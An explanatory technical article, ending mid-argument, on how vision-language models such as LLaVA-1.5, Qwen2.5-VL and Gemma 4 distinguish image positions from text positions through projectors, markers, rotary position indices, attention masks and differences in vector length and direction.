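# How vision-language models distinguish image and text positions internally

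## How an image enters a language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into three parts: a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors; a language model, which processes and generates text; and a mechanism that connects the two. The most common mechanism puts the image's vectors into the same sequence as the text prompt's vectors, and the language model processes the whole sequence with one set of weights.

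Each slot in that sequence is a position, and each position holds one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that changes from layer to layer. An image position starts from a piece of the image, and a text position starts from a word or part of a word. Users assume the model can tell image from text, for example when they ask it to describe an image in a prompt that also contains a misleading caption. How the model does this is not obvious, because the step that joins image and text discards the label that distinguished them.

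### From pixels to vectors

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model. It is old by now but still a good example, because its design is about as simple as any and researchers still use it to study how these models work internally. Its language model is Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's Llama, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors.

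Suppose a user supplies a photograph. The software makes it square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP cuts the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of colour values and maps that list to a vector with a linear layer. It then adds a second vector that records the patch's position in the grid. *Multi-Modal Support*, from vLLM (an open-source program for running language models), reproduces code that shows one more vector at the front, the class token, which summarises the whole picture.

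These 577 vectors pass through CLIP's layers, 24 of them according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Inside CLIP, every patch can draw on every other patch, earlier or later in the sequence (Lin, Lin and colleagues, *Speculative Decoding Reimagined for Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025). The vector for a patch of sky in the top corner may therefore carry information about a dog at the bottom, so an image position doesn't necessarily represent only its own 14 by 14 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 takes the vectors from the second-to-last layer, the default in Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation, and drops the class token, which leaves 576 vectors.

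The vectors are still the wrong width for the language model, so a small network called the projector converts them. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single matrix. Liu and colleagues later replaced the matrix with two layers and a nonlinear function between them. The projector works on one vector at a time, so the number of vectors stays the same. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers become 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers, the width of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna.

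The projector's output vectors have the same width as word embeddings, which is all that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) claims for them. *X-LLaVA* describes them as a word-embedding format that the language model can understand, which could wrongly suggest that a patch showing a car comes out near the vector for "car". *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the projector's output as having no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. Training does not require image vectors to match word vectors. Developers first train the projector alone on images with captions, then train the projector and language model together on conversations about images. In both stages they score the model on the text it produces, so the image vectors can take any values that lead to the right text.

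### The splice

A tokeniser cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its ID number. The language model then looks up each ID in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, per ID. A text position can therefore start only from a vector in that table, while an image position can start from any vector the projector outputs.

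A placeholder in the prompt marks where the image belongs. It is the word "image" in angle brackets, which the tokeniser turns into the ID 32000. In an example from vLLM, the prompt is almost identical to the one above and asks "What's the content of the image?" The tokeniser produces 22 IDs, the sixth of which is the placeholder. The software then inserts 575 more copies of 32000, so that there is one for every image vector. The sequence now has 597 positions: five for text, 576 for the image (over 96 per cent of the total) and 16 more for text.

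The Hugging Face code compares each ID with 32000 and builds a list of true and false values, with true marking each match. It stops with an error if the number of placeholders differs from the number of image vectors. Otherwise, it overwrites the embedding at each "true" position with a projected image vector, in order. The language model then receives 597 vectors of equal width, position indices that number the slots, and a mask that controls which positions may draw on which. It does not receive the list that marks the image positions. Hugging Face also lets a programmer leave out the IDs and pass in the vectors directly.

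A researcher who keeps the software's list of image positions can identify all 576 without error, which makes experiments easy to set up. The model does not receive this list, so it can distinguish image positions from text positions only by using what it can recover from the vectors, their order and their surroundings.

The placeholder gives the model no information, because it is removed before the first layer. Its number is arbitrary. LLaVA's original code used −200, which could not be a row in any embedding table. A marker, by contrast, is a token or label that stays in the sequence and announces or bounds an input, such as a start-of-image token or the word "Caption:" before a caption. It has its own embedding, and other positions can read it. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) notes that Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma-3 wrap their images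 in markers and that LLaVA-1.5 does not. Authors write the same bracketed word for LLaVA's placeholder and for other models' markers, which hides the difference.

### What the layers do with the sequence

A transformer, the kind of network that all these language models are, does not replace the vector at a position as it goes from one layer to the next. It adds to it. Neo and colleagues write the update as

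$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention part of the layer contributes, and $f_i^l$ is what a feed-forward network contributes. The running sum is the residual stream. Whatever the projector put into an image position stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together determine how much $i$ takes from $j$:

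$$\text{weight}_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into nonnegative weights that add up to one. Position $i$ receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The causal mask $M$ is zero where $j$ comes no later than $i$ and minus infinity elsewhere, so a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions.

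In LLaVA-1.5, the image comes before the question, so the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the image positions. Given the same image and the same five tokens before it, the activations at those positions are identical whether the user asks about the dog or the weather. The model has to select the relevant part of the image later in the sequence, at the question's positions and at the last position, from which it predicts the first word of its answer.

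An attention head computes queries and keys with the same matrices at every image and text position. So if a head attends to image positions and not to text, the difference must come from the vectors at those positions, including whatever earlier layers have added to them, or from the position indices. For example, if image keys share a direction, a head whose queries point along that direction will attend to the image positions without any label marking them.

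### Three designs

LLaVA-1.5 is a spliced model, meaning it inserts projected image vectors into the text sequence at the input. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong et al., 2026) calls this in-context injection. The image vectors have their own positions in the residual stream, where each layer updates them slightly, and image patches can draw on earlier patches, just as words draw on earlier words. Some spliced models, such as Fuyu, have no vision encoder and map raw patches directly to the language model's width. The software still inserts the results at placeholder positions, so the transformer still has to distinguish image positions from text positions.

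Other developers keep the image out of the sequence, which contains only text, and supply its features through attention. In gated cross-attention, extra blocks between the language model's layers let each text position attend to the image features, and a learned gate scales the result. The gate starts at zero, so when training begins the language model behaves exactly as it did without the encoder. A variant adds no cross-attention blocks and places the image features among the keys and values of the existing attention, using a separate projector for each layer. In both designs, the image features have no queries, so they never attend to one another inside the language model. The residual stream has no image positions to confuse with text positions, and the architecture determines which inputs are visual.

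A third group of models turns the image into tokens. A separate network, the image tokeniser, replaces each part of the picture with the closest entry in a fixed list of learned codes, and each code has an ID in the same vocabulary as the word pieces. The model looks up image and text embeddings in one table, so the software doesn't have to overwrite any embeddings. This design is common among native multimodal models, which developers train from scratch on images and text together instead of adapting a finished text model. Some native models take continuous patch vectors instead. Because no code shares an ID with a word piece, each token's ID shows whether it represents image or text. A model could learn which few thousand embeddings belong to images, much as it learns which tokens are digits, but it may not use that information.

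### Information present and information used

An activation can encode a property that doesn't affect the model's behavior. Some methods detect which properties are encoded, and others test which ones affect behavior. Much confusion comes from treating evidence that a property is encoded as evidence that the model uses it.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a position came from the image. Hua and colleagues train a second probe on shuffled labels to check that the first has not just memorised its data. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. The logit lens takes the model's output layer, normally applied only to the final layer, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer to see which word scores highest. This can also show that information is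 present, in a form close to words, but not that the model uses it. A meaningless result does not prove that the information is missing.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. A change is evidence that the model uses something in the copied activations. Ablation removes or replaces a component, a position or a signal. Neo and colleagues, for instance, replace chosen image vectors with an average over 50,000 images, so that the replacement has a typical magnitude. If performance falls, the model was using what the researcher removed, unless the fall came from inserting a vector unlike any in its training.

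A steering vector is a vector that a researcher derives from contrasting inputs or finds by optimisation, then adds to the residual stream while the model runs. If the output changes, the model can respond to that direction. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction than a patch or an ablation gives, because ordinary inputs may never change the residual stream in the same way.

Text vectors come from an embedding table and image vectors come from a projector, so a classifier can very likely tell them apart at the first layer. That does not mean any attention head uses the difference.

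Hua and colleagues treat this as a binding problem, in which the model has to connect the words "the image" in a prompt with particular positions. The model might use markers, as it would to keep track of two passages labelled with arbitrary names. It might also use the content, since the image vectors are the same with or without a label. The evidence therefore needs to establish three things: whether anything other than the image vectors indicates which positions are visual, whether the model could identify those positions without such markers, and which source it uses when it has both.

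## What models are told about which positions are visual

LLaVA-1.5's software uses its list of image positions only to insert the image vectors, then discards it. Developers of newer models give the language model more of that information. Many put a marker before and after the image. Some number image positions differently from text positions, let image positions attend to one another in both directions, or add extra vectors to them inside the language model.

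A vector added at an image position to mark it as visual becomes part of the residual stream, so later layers can read it there. A position index or a mask changes only the attention weights and doesn't label the position itself. Developers can also give image positions their own weights, so that the software handles the distinction instead of the model.

Technical reports, configuration files and code show that a signal is available to a model, but not that the model relies on it. If image vectors already differ greatly from text vectors, training may do little to make the model use a marker as well.

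### Markers around the image

Hua and colleagues list the image markers used by several model families. Qwen2.5-VL has "vision start" and "vision end" tokens, Gemma 3 has "start of image" and "end of image", and InternVL3 has its own image tags. Text has fewer markers. In the prompts Hua and colleagues wrote, the word "Caption:" comes before the caption, and no marker closes it.

Gemma 4, Google DeepMind's current open family, also has image markers, although *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't mention them. The report lists control tokens only for purposes such as conversation turns, tool calls and reasoning. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the 12-billion-parameter model separate IDs for the image start token (255999), the image end token (258882) and the placeholder (258880). MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, replaces each image in a Gemma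 4 prompt with the start token, one placeholder per image vector, and the end token.

A marker labels only its own position, and an image position can pick up information from it only through attention. The causal mask lets image positions attend to the start marker but not to the end marker, which comes after them. Suppose the start marker is in slot 3, six image positions fill slots 4 to 9, and the end marker is in slot 10. When a layer updates slot 4, it can draw on slots 0 to 4, so an attention head can copy part of the start marker's value vector into the residual stream at slot 4. The same is true for slots 5 to 9.

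The end marker comes after all six image positions, and the mask blocks attention to later positions in every layer. The marker therefore cannot affect the image positions, even indirectly, and deleting it would leave their activations unchanged.

The end-of-image marker can still affect the answer, because it can attend to the whole image and later text can attend to it. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Chameleon and Emu3, two native multimodal models, much of the image's content reaches the text through this token.

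There is some evidence that image positions do take something from their marker. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding Through Delimiter Token Scaling*, examined attention in Qwen2.5-VL when the prompt contains several images. Positions in each image attended strongly to the marker of their own image and only weakly to the markers of the others. They split what attention delivers to position $q$ into two sums:

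$$\text{output}_q = \sum_{d} p_{q,d}\,v_d + \sum_{j} p_{q,j}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ runs over the markers, $j$ runs over all other positions up to $q$, $p$ is an attention weight and $v$ is a value vector. Positions in the same image put much of their weight on the same marker, so they receive a similar added vector. Lee and colleagues describe this as tagging each image. In one example, for the third image, the term from its own marker was about 15 times larger than the term from the second image's marker and 30 times larger than the term from the first's.

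So a marker can change the vectors at the image positions. Lee and colleagues studied how a model separates one image from another, though. A start marker could separate an image from text in the same way, but the text after the image can attend to that marker too. This change would be specific to the image only if the model had learned to attend to the marker more from image positions than from text positions.

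The sources don't always agree on which models have markers. Hua and colleagues class LLaVA-OneVision, a later member of the LLaVA family, as having none. Serra and colleagues report an end-of-image token in all six models they study, including LLaVA-OneVision, and Lee and colleagues use a method that rescales LLaVA-OneVision's markers. The three groups may be counting different tokens or running different code. Researchers whose experiments depend on this should print the sequence their software builds.

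Some models also insert extra tokens within the visual input. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) mentions designs with a token at the end of each row of patches. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, puts a text timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of video frames, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). These tokens can influence the image positions that follow them, even under a causal mask.

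### Vectors added to image positions

The most direct signal is a modality embedding, a learned vector that the model adds to every position of one kind. ViLT, a vision-language model from 2021, had one for text and one for images:

$$z = [\,t_1 + e_{\text{text}},\ \dots,\ t_n + e_{\text{text}},\ v_1 + e_{\text{image}},\ \dots,\ v_m + e_{\text{image}}\,]$$

where $t$ stands for text vectors, $v$ for image vectors and $e$ for the two modality embeddings. Every position in ViLT therefore enters the first layer with a label already in its vector.

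Current open models seem to have dropped modality embeddings. Neither the Qwen3-VL report nor the Gemma 4 report describes one. One possible reason is that the projector can already serve the same purpose. A projector like LLaVA-1.5's ends in a linear layer, which normally adds a constant bias vector to every output. Only image positions would receive this vector, so training could turn it into a modality embedding.

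Some newer models do add vectors to image positions only, but for other reasons. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder. Instead, it maps each 48-by-48-pixel patch to the language model's width with a single matrix multiplication, then adds a vector that depends on the patch's coordinates in the image to preserve the spatial layout. Text positions get no such vector, so the language model could use coordinate information as a sign that a position is visual.

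Qwen3-VL uses a method called DeepStack to add image information at several depths. It takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, passes each set through its own small projector, and adds the results to the activations at the image positions in the first three layers of the language model. This is meant to preserve visual detail that the encoder's last layer may have lost, but it also separates image positions from text positions. If the added vectors share a common component, that component works like a modality embedding added three more times.

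With DeepStack, the software also has to keep the list of image positions after the initial splice, because it uses the list to add the vectors at the right positions. An experiment that edits only the input vectors of Qwen3-VL would miss these later additions.

The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, might mark image positions in another way. They have per-layer embeddings, an extra table that gives each layer a vector for the token at each position. If the software looked up the placeholder's ID in that table, all image positions would receive the same vector at a given layer, which would amount to a modality embedding. The Gemma 4 report doesn't specify what image positions receive.

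### Token IDs in a shared vocabulary

Chameleon and Emu3 give image codes and word pieces IDs in one vocabulary, so each position's embedding shows from the start whether it is image or text. Serra and colleagues note that both models learn to predict image tokens as well as text tokens. At each step, such a model has to favour either image codes or words as the next token, so training rewards it for tracking whether it is inside an image. LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral, which they also study, learn to predict only text, so their training provides no comparable reward for this tracking.

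Emu3 also has a small group of tokens that describe the size of the image and work much like markers.

### Position indices

Attention on its own has no sense of order. Most current language models add order with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) works through the simplest case, in which a query and a key have only two numbers each. The pair of numbers is a point in a plane. At index $m$, RoPE rotates the point by the angle $m\theta$:

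$$R_m = \begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta\\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

For a query at index $m$ and a key at index $n$, the product becomes

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q^{\top} R_{n-m}\, k$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the difference $n-m$. Real queries and keys have many such pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates at its own speed.

With RoPE, each layer rotates its queries and keys after computing them, and uses the rotated versions only to calculate attention weights. Each head builds its output to the residual stream from the values, which are not rotated, so RoPE itself does not add anything to the stream.

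The vectors that enter the language model's first layer do not encode its rotary indices, so a probe that separates image from text at that point must be using other information. In later layers, the vectors can reflect the indices indirectly, because the indices influence how much each position attends to the others.

LLaVA-1.5 numbers image and text tokens in a single sequence, so its position indices don't distinguish image from text. They also represent the image's layout poorly, since vertically adjacent patches are 24 positions apart.

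Qwen2-VL introduced MRoPE, a version of rotary position embedding with three indices per position, for time, height and width. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that a text token has the same index on all three axes, and that all patches of an image share one time index while their height and width indices follow their positions in the grid. The next segment of input starts just after the highest index used so far (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025).

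Take four text tokens, then an image that yields a grid of two rows and three columns, then more text:

| Input | Time | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text tokens | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Image, top row | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Image, bottom row | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Text after the image | 7, 8, … | 7, 8, … | 7, 8, … |

The highest index in the image is 6, so text resumes at 7, even though ten slots come before it. The start and end markers are ordinary tokens and follow the rule for text. In Qwen2.5-VL, they would be the tokens at indices 3 and 7, respectively.

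A larger example in AWS's *M-RoPE (Multimodal Rotary Position Embedding)*, which documents an implementation of Qwen3-VL, follows the same rules. Twelve text tokens come before a 16 by 16 grid of image patches. The image fills 256 slots but uses only indices 12 to 27, and text resumes at 28. The software also numbers the slots in sequence for the causal mask, so patches that share an index still have an order.

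MRoPE divides each query and key into three parts and rotates each part by its own index. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) writes this out, and the resulting attention score, before scaling and masking, is a sum of three terms:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a\in\{t,h,w\}} q_i^{(a)\top}\, R_{a_j-a_i}\, k_j^{(a)}$$

Here $t$, $h$ and $w$ are the three axes, and $a_i$ is the index of position $i$ on axis $a$. Between two text tokens, the difference in index is always the same on all three axes, so MRoPE reduces to ordinary RoPE.

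Images break this pattern. The text token at 7 is four steps from the text token at 3 on every axis, but it is three steps from the bottom-right patch in time, two in height and one in width. Two patches of the same image have a time difference of zero, which two different text tokens never have. A model could in principle use these differences to tell whether an image is involved.

The top-left patch is an exception because its indices are 4, 4 and 4, the same as a text token would have there. The indices therefore don't identify this patch as visual to a text token elsewhere in the prompt.

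Even for the other patches, the three differences only affect an attention head's scores, which also depend on the content of the query and key. The head doesn't receive the differences as numbers. It could learn queries and keys that use them, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will. The developers said they aimed to represent space and time, not to label images.

The software can also depart from the published rules. For a time, Hugging Face's Transformers library multiplied the time index of still images in Qwen2.5-VL by a factor meant for video, according to the library's *Fix Qwen2.5-VL temporal RoPE scaling applied to still images*. With a factor of two, the time index in the example would have been 8 instead of 4. Experiments that ran the affected code therefore used different position signals from those described in the model's report.

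Qwen3-VL keeps the three axes but assigns them to different pairs of numbers in each query and key. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. Earlier Qwen models gave each axis its own block of pairs, so each axis had a different range of speeds. Qwen3-VL alternates the axes across the pairs, which its report says improves long-range position modelling for video. In the AWS example, 24 pairs encode time, 20 encode height and 20 encode width.

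Other schemes distinguish image from text more clearly. *EditVerse* (2025), on a model for editing and generating images and video, states that its encoding is meant to distinguish text, image and video. The encoding gives each token four indices, for place in the sequence, video time, height and width. Height and width are always zero for text. According to *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), IL-RoPE and Omni-RoPE also set these two indices to zero for text. Any two text tokens then have a spatial difference of zero, however far apart they are in the prompt.

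A model can also keep a single position index and change its step size. V2PE, described in *RIG-RoPE* (2026), advances the index less for an image position than for a text token, which shortens the distance between the image and later text. Circle-RoPE goes further by placing all patches at an equal distance from the text, so no patch has an advantage because of its position.

Gemma 4 takes a simpler approach. Its report describes two-dimensional encoding for the image input, ordinary RoPE in the language model's local layers, and a variant called p-RoPE in its global layers. With the published setting, p-RoPE rotates only a quarter of the dimensions. The other dimensions contribute to the query-key product regardless of position, so the model could use them to pick out image keys by their content.

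### Attention masks

Under a causal mask, the top-left patch cannot attend to any other patch inside the language model, while the bottom-right patch can attend to all of them. This difference comes from reading the grid row by row, not from the content of the picture.

Some models relax the mask inside an image. In terms of the mask $M$, which the model adds to the attention scores, the rule becomes

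$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i, \text{ or } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same image}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Image patches can now attend to one another in both directions, but all other attention stays causal, so a question after the image still can't affect the image positions.

Gemma 3 works this way while it processes the prompt, as zzhbrr (2025), in *[Feature] Support bidirectional attention for Gemma-3* explains. That page is a proposed change to SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang supported only causal attention during prompt processing until its developers merged the change in February 2026. Before then, the same Gemma 3 weights could run with different masks depending on the software.

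Gemma 4's technical report mentions non-causal attention in the vision encoder but not in the language model. However, a Gemma 4 configuration file on Hugging Face sets the language model's two-way attention to "vision". For the encoder-free 12B model, vLLM's *gemma4 unified* lists two-way attention among the functions the model's code inherits. The code can therefore apply a two-way mask, but this doesn't show that the released 12B model turns it on.

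Building the mask requires locating the image. *rlx-gemma 0.2.6*, an independent implementation, searches the token IDs for stretches of image or audio content and lets positions within the same stretch attend to each other. The placeholder's ID can therefore affect the computation through the mask, even though it never reaches the language model as a vector.

This kind of mask keeps some attention scores that the model would otherwise discard, but it does not label image positions. The scores are computed from the same queries and keys as before. The mask affects the residual stream indirectly, by letting an early patch take in information from later ones. The patch still cannot attend to the end marker, which lies outside the span of image content.

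Two-way attention doesn't suit Chameleon and Emu3, which learn to predict each image token from the tokens before it. If a position could attend to later image tokens during training, it could copy the token it is supposed to predict. Lee and colleagues also describe attention as causal in the models they test, which include Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

Gemma 4 also limits attention by distance, for image and text positions alike. Most of its layers are local, so a position can attend only to others within a window, which the configuration file sets to 1,024 positions. Text further than that from an image can attend to it directly only in the global layers. Most Gemma 4 models have one global layer for every five local layers.

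### Separate weights for image positions

The designs so far process image and text positions with the same matrices. A developer can instead give each kind its own. CogVLM, a model from 2023, is a well-known example. Each layer has one set of query, key and value matrices for text and another for images, as well as two feed-forward networks. For queries, this means

$$q_i = \begin{cases} W_{\text{image}}\,h_i & \text{if } i \text{ is an image position}\\ W_{\text{text}}\,h_i & \text{if } i \text{ is a text position}\end{cases}$$

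The image and text positions still attend to one another, but in every layer the software uses its list of image positions to choose which matrices to apply.

Separate weights for image and text positions give a stronger guarantee than a marker does that the two can be distinguished. Even if an image position and a text position held identical vectors, the two sets of weights could turn them into different queries, keys and values, without the model needing to detect which one was visual.

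Some versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which also send different positions to different weights. But in a standard mixture of experts, a small learned network chooses the weights based on the activation at each position. Some experts may come to specialise in images, but only if image positions can already be identified from their activations. The reports on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 do not describe weights reserved for image positions inside the language model.

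### Signals by model

The table lists the signals in the main open models. A dash means the documents discussed above don't describe that signal for that model.

| Model | Markers | Position indices in the language model | Attention within an image | Other signals at image positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | One per slot, as for text | Causal | None |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Before and after the image | Time, height and width | Causal | — |
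| Qwen3-VL | Text timestamps in video | Time, height and width, interleaved | Causal | Image vectors added in the first three layers |
| InternVL3 | Image tags | — | Causal | — |
| Gemma 3 | Before and after the image | — | Two-way | — |
| Gemma 4 with a vision encoder | Before and after the image | One per slot, as for text | Two-way in a published configuration | Per-layer embeddings in E2B and E4B, with unstated treatment of images |
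| Gemma 4 12B | Before and after the image | One per slot, as for text | Code supports two-way | Coordinate vectors added before the first layer |
| Chameleon and Emu3 | End-of-image token; image size in Emu3 | — | Causal | Separate token IDs for image codes |

LLaVA-1.5 has unusually few explicit signals, so a result from it may not carry over to Qwen3-VL or Gemma 4. Model families also change their signals between releases, so a family's name is not a reliable guide to which signals a model uses. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) lists Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 among the newer open models, and neither necessarily keeps its predecessor's design.

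Developers of closed models disclose little about their input formats. Liu, Zhang and Xiao tested two Gemini models through Google's API, but they examined internal activations only in open models. An API accepts an image and returns text without showing the sequence the model processes. According to its report, Gemma 4 uses the same tokeniser as Gemini 2.5, so Gemini's vocabulary may well include the same image markers. That would not show where Gemini places the markers, or whether it also has special position indices, masks or weights for images.

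## How image and text positions differ in their activations

LLaVA-1.5 has almost none of the markers, position indices or masks that developers add to distinguish image positions from text positions. If the model can distinguish them, it must do so mostly from the vectors, which differ in both direction and length at the input. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference survives in later layers, partly because they study different models and measure different things.

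### Direction at the input

Hua and colleagues measured the vectors as they enter the language model, before any layer has processed them. They took 200 prompts from a dataset, and from each prompt one image vector and one caption vector. They then compared pairs of vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths. Averaged over 16 combinations of model and dataset, it was 0.325 between two image vectors and 0.101 between two caption vectors, for a mean of 0.213 within a modality. Between an image vector and a caption vector it was 0.020, which is close to what unrelated vectors would give. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero.

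The score for two image vectors says the most about how a model could find its image positions. If every vector is first divided by its length, the average similarity of two independent draws from a group equals the squared length of the group's mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot u'] = \|\bar{u}\|^2$$

A score of 0.325 therefore means that the average of these image vectors has a length of about 0.57. This length would be near zero if the vectors pointed in all directions equally, so they share a large common component. Caption vectors share a smaller one, of length 0.32, and the similarity of 0.020 between image and caption vectors means the two average vectors are about 84 degrees apart. These figures are rough because the averages pool several models. An attention head could use a common component like the one in the image vectors to identify image positions without a marker. The projector's bias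 vector is one possible source of this component.

Hua and colleagues also trained a linear probe to separate the two kinds of vector, using two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The probe was 99.9 per cent accurate. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 49.1 per cent, about chance. They needed this control because each vector has thousands of entries and a dataset supplied only 400 vectors, so a linear classifier could have fitted almost any labelling of its training data.

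The probe's success is unsurprising, because text vectors come from a fixed table and training doesn't push the projector's output to match them. Common words such as "a" also appear in many captions, so the test data probably contained some of the same vectors as the probe's training data. The result shows that the input to every model tested contains information about whether a position holds image or text, but it doesn't show anything about later layers.

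### Length at the input

Image vectors are also much longer than text vectors. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured average lengths in four models, using 1,000 samples from three image benchmarks:

| Model | Image, before the projector | Image, after the projector | Text embedding | Image-to-text ratio after the projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.71 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
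| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484.24 | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 137.93 | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.44 | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

The gap in length between image and text vectors starts in the vision encoder, a deep transformer whose vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer. LLaVA-1.5's projector lengthens them further. The other three projectors, which all contain a normalisation layer, shorten them, but Qwen2.5-VL's image vectors are still 66 times as long as its text vectors. Lengths also vary a lot within a model. In LLaVA-1.5 the standard deviation is 45.58, larger than the mean, so a few very long vectors raise the average and a typical image vector is probably shorter than 40.

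The markers around the image also have unusually long embeddings. In Qwen2.5-VL, the "vision end" token has the longest embedding in the vocabulary, at 2.15, and "vision start" has the second longest, at 1.40. The average is about 0.90. In Qwen2-VL, both exceed 2.3, while the longest ordinary token is just over 1. Li and colleagues think the model adapts its markers to the long image vectors. The length could also be a side effect of training, because the original text model didn't use these tokens and they then appeared in every image prompt.

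A model can't read the length of a vector directly, though. Current language models are almost all "pre-norm", meaning that each attention or feed-forward part normalises its input before doing anything else. The usual method, RMSNorm, works like this, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}\odot g$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries in the vector $h$, and $g$ is a list of learned multipliers, one per entry. Doubling $h$ doesn't change the result. A vector of length 57 therefore produces the same queries, keys and values as a vector of length 1 that points the same way. Li and colleagues use this to reject an earlier explanation, that long image vectors do harm through rotary position encoding. The rotation acts on queries and keys, which the model computes after normalising.

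### Why long vectors turn slowly

Length matters at the next step, when the layer adds its output to the vector in the residual stream. That vector is the original one, not the normalised copy. The size of the update doesn't depend on how long the vector was, so the same update has less effect on the direction of a long vector. If the update has length $C$ and makes an angle $\phi$ with $h$, then $h$ turns by an angle $\theta$, where

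$$\tan\theta=\frac{C\sin\phi}{\|h\|+C\cos\phi}$$

When an update of length $C$ is at right angles to $h$, it turns $h$ by an angle $\theta$, where $\tan\theta = C/\|h\|$. For example, an update of length 5 turns a vector of length 10 by about 27 degrees and a vector of length 100 by about 3 degrees.

With the lengths from LLaVA-1.5, a first update of that size would turn a text vector of length 1 by 79 degrees and an image vector of length 40 by 7 degrees. The imbalance shrinks with depth, because the updates make both vectors longer. After $n$ updates of length 5, each at right angles to the vector so far, a vector of initial length $L$ has length

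$$\sqrt{L^2+25n}$$

After 32 updates, the text vector has grown from 1 to about 28 and the image vector from 40 to 49, so the ratio has fallen from 40 to 1.7. The update size is made up, but *HiViS* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots a similar pattern for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The model's image activations are larger and more variable than its text activations in early layers, and the two are roughly level by the last layer.

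Li and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring the cosine similarity between each position's vector before and after every layer. A high similarity means that the layer barely turned the vector. In the models they tested, vectors at image positions turned more slowly than vectors at text positions. The difference was large in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL and smaller in Kimi-VL and the GLM model, which have smaller length gaps.

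Ovis 2.5 is an exception to this pattern. It represents each patch as a weighted mix of rows from a learned visual table. Those rows have an average length of 64.00, against 1.38 for text, yet image and text positions turn at almost the same rate. Li and colleagues suggest that using a visual vocabulary somehow prevents the effect. A simpler explanation is that the vectors entering Ovis's first layer may be much shorter than the table's rows. The reported row lengths, with a mean of 64.00 and a standard deviation of 0.71, match those of vectors made of 4,096 random draws from a standard normal distribution, which developers often use to fill a new embedding table. Mixing unrelated vectors shortens them, so an equal mix of 64 such rows has a length of only 8.

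### Does the length gap do harm?

Li and colleagues argue that unequal turning stops image and text vectors from lining up and so weakens attention to the relevant part of the image. Their proof treats each update as a turn in a random direction. On that assumption, the expected cosine similarity between an image vector and a text vector shrinks at each layer by a factor of

$$\gamma=\cos\theta_{\text{image}}\,\cos\theta_{\text{text}}$$

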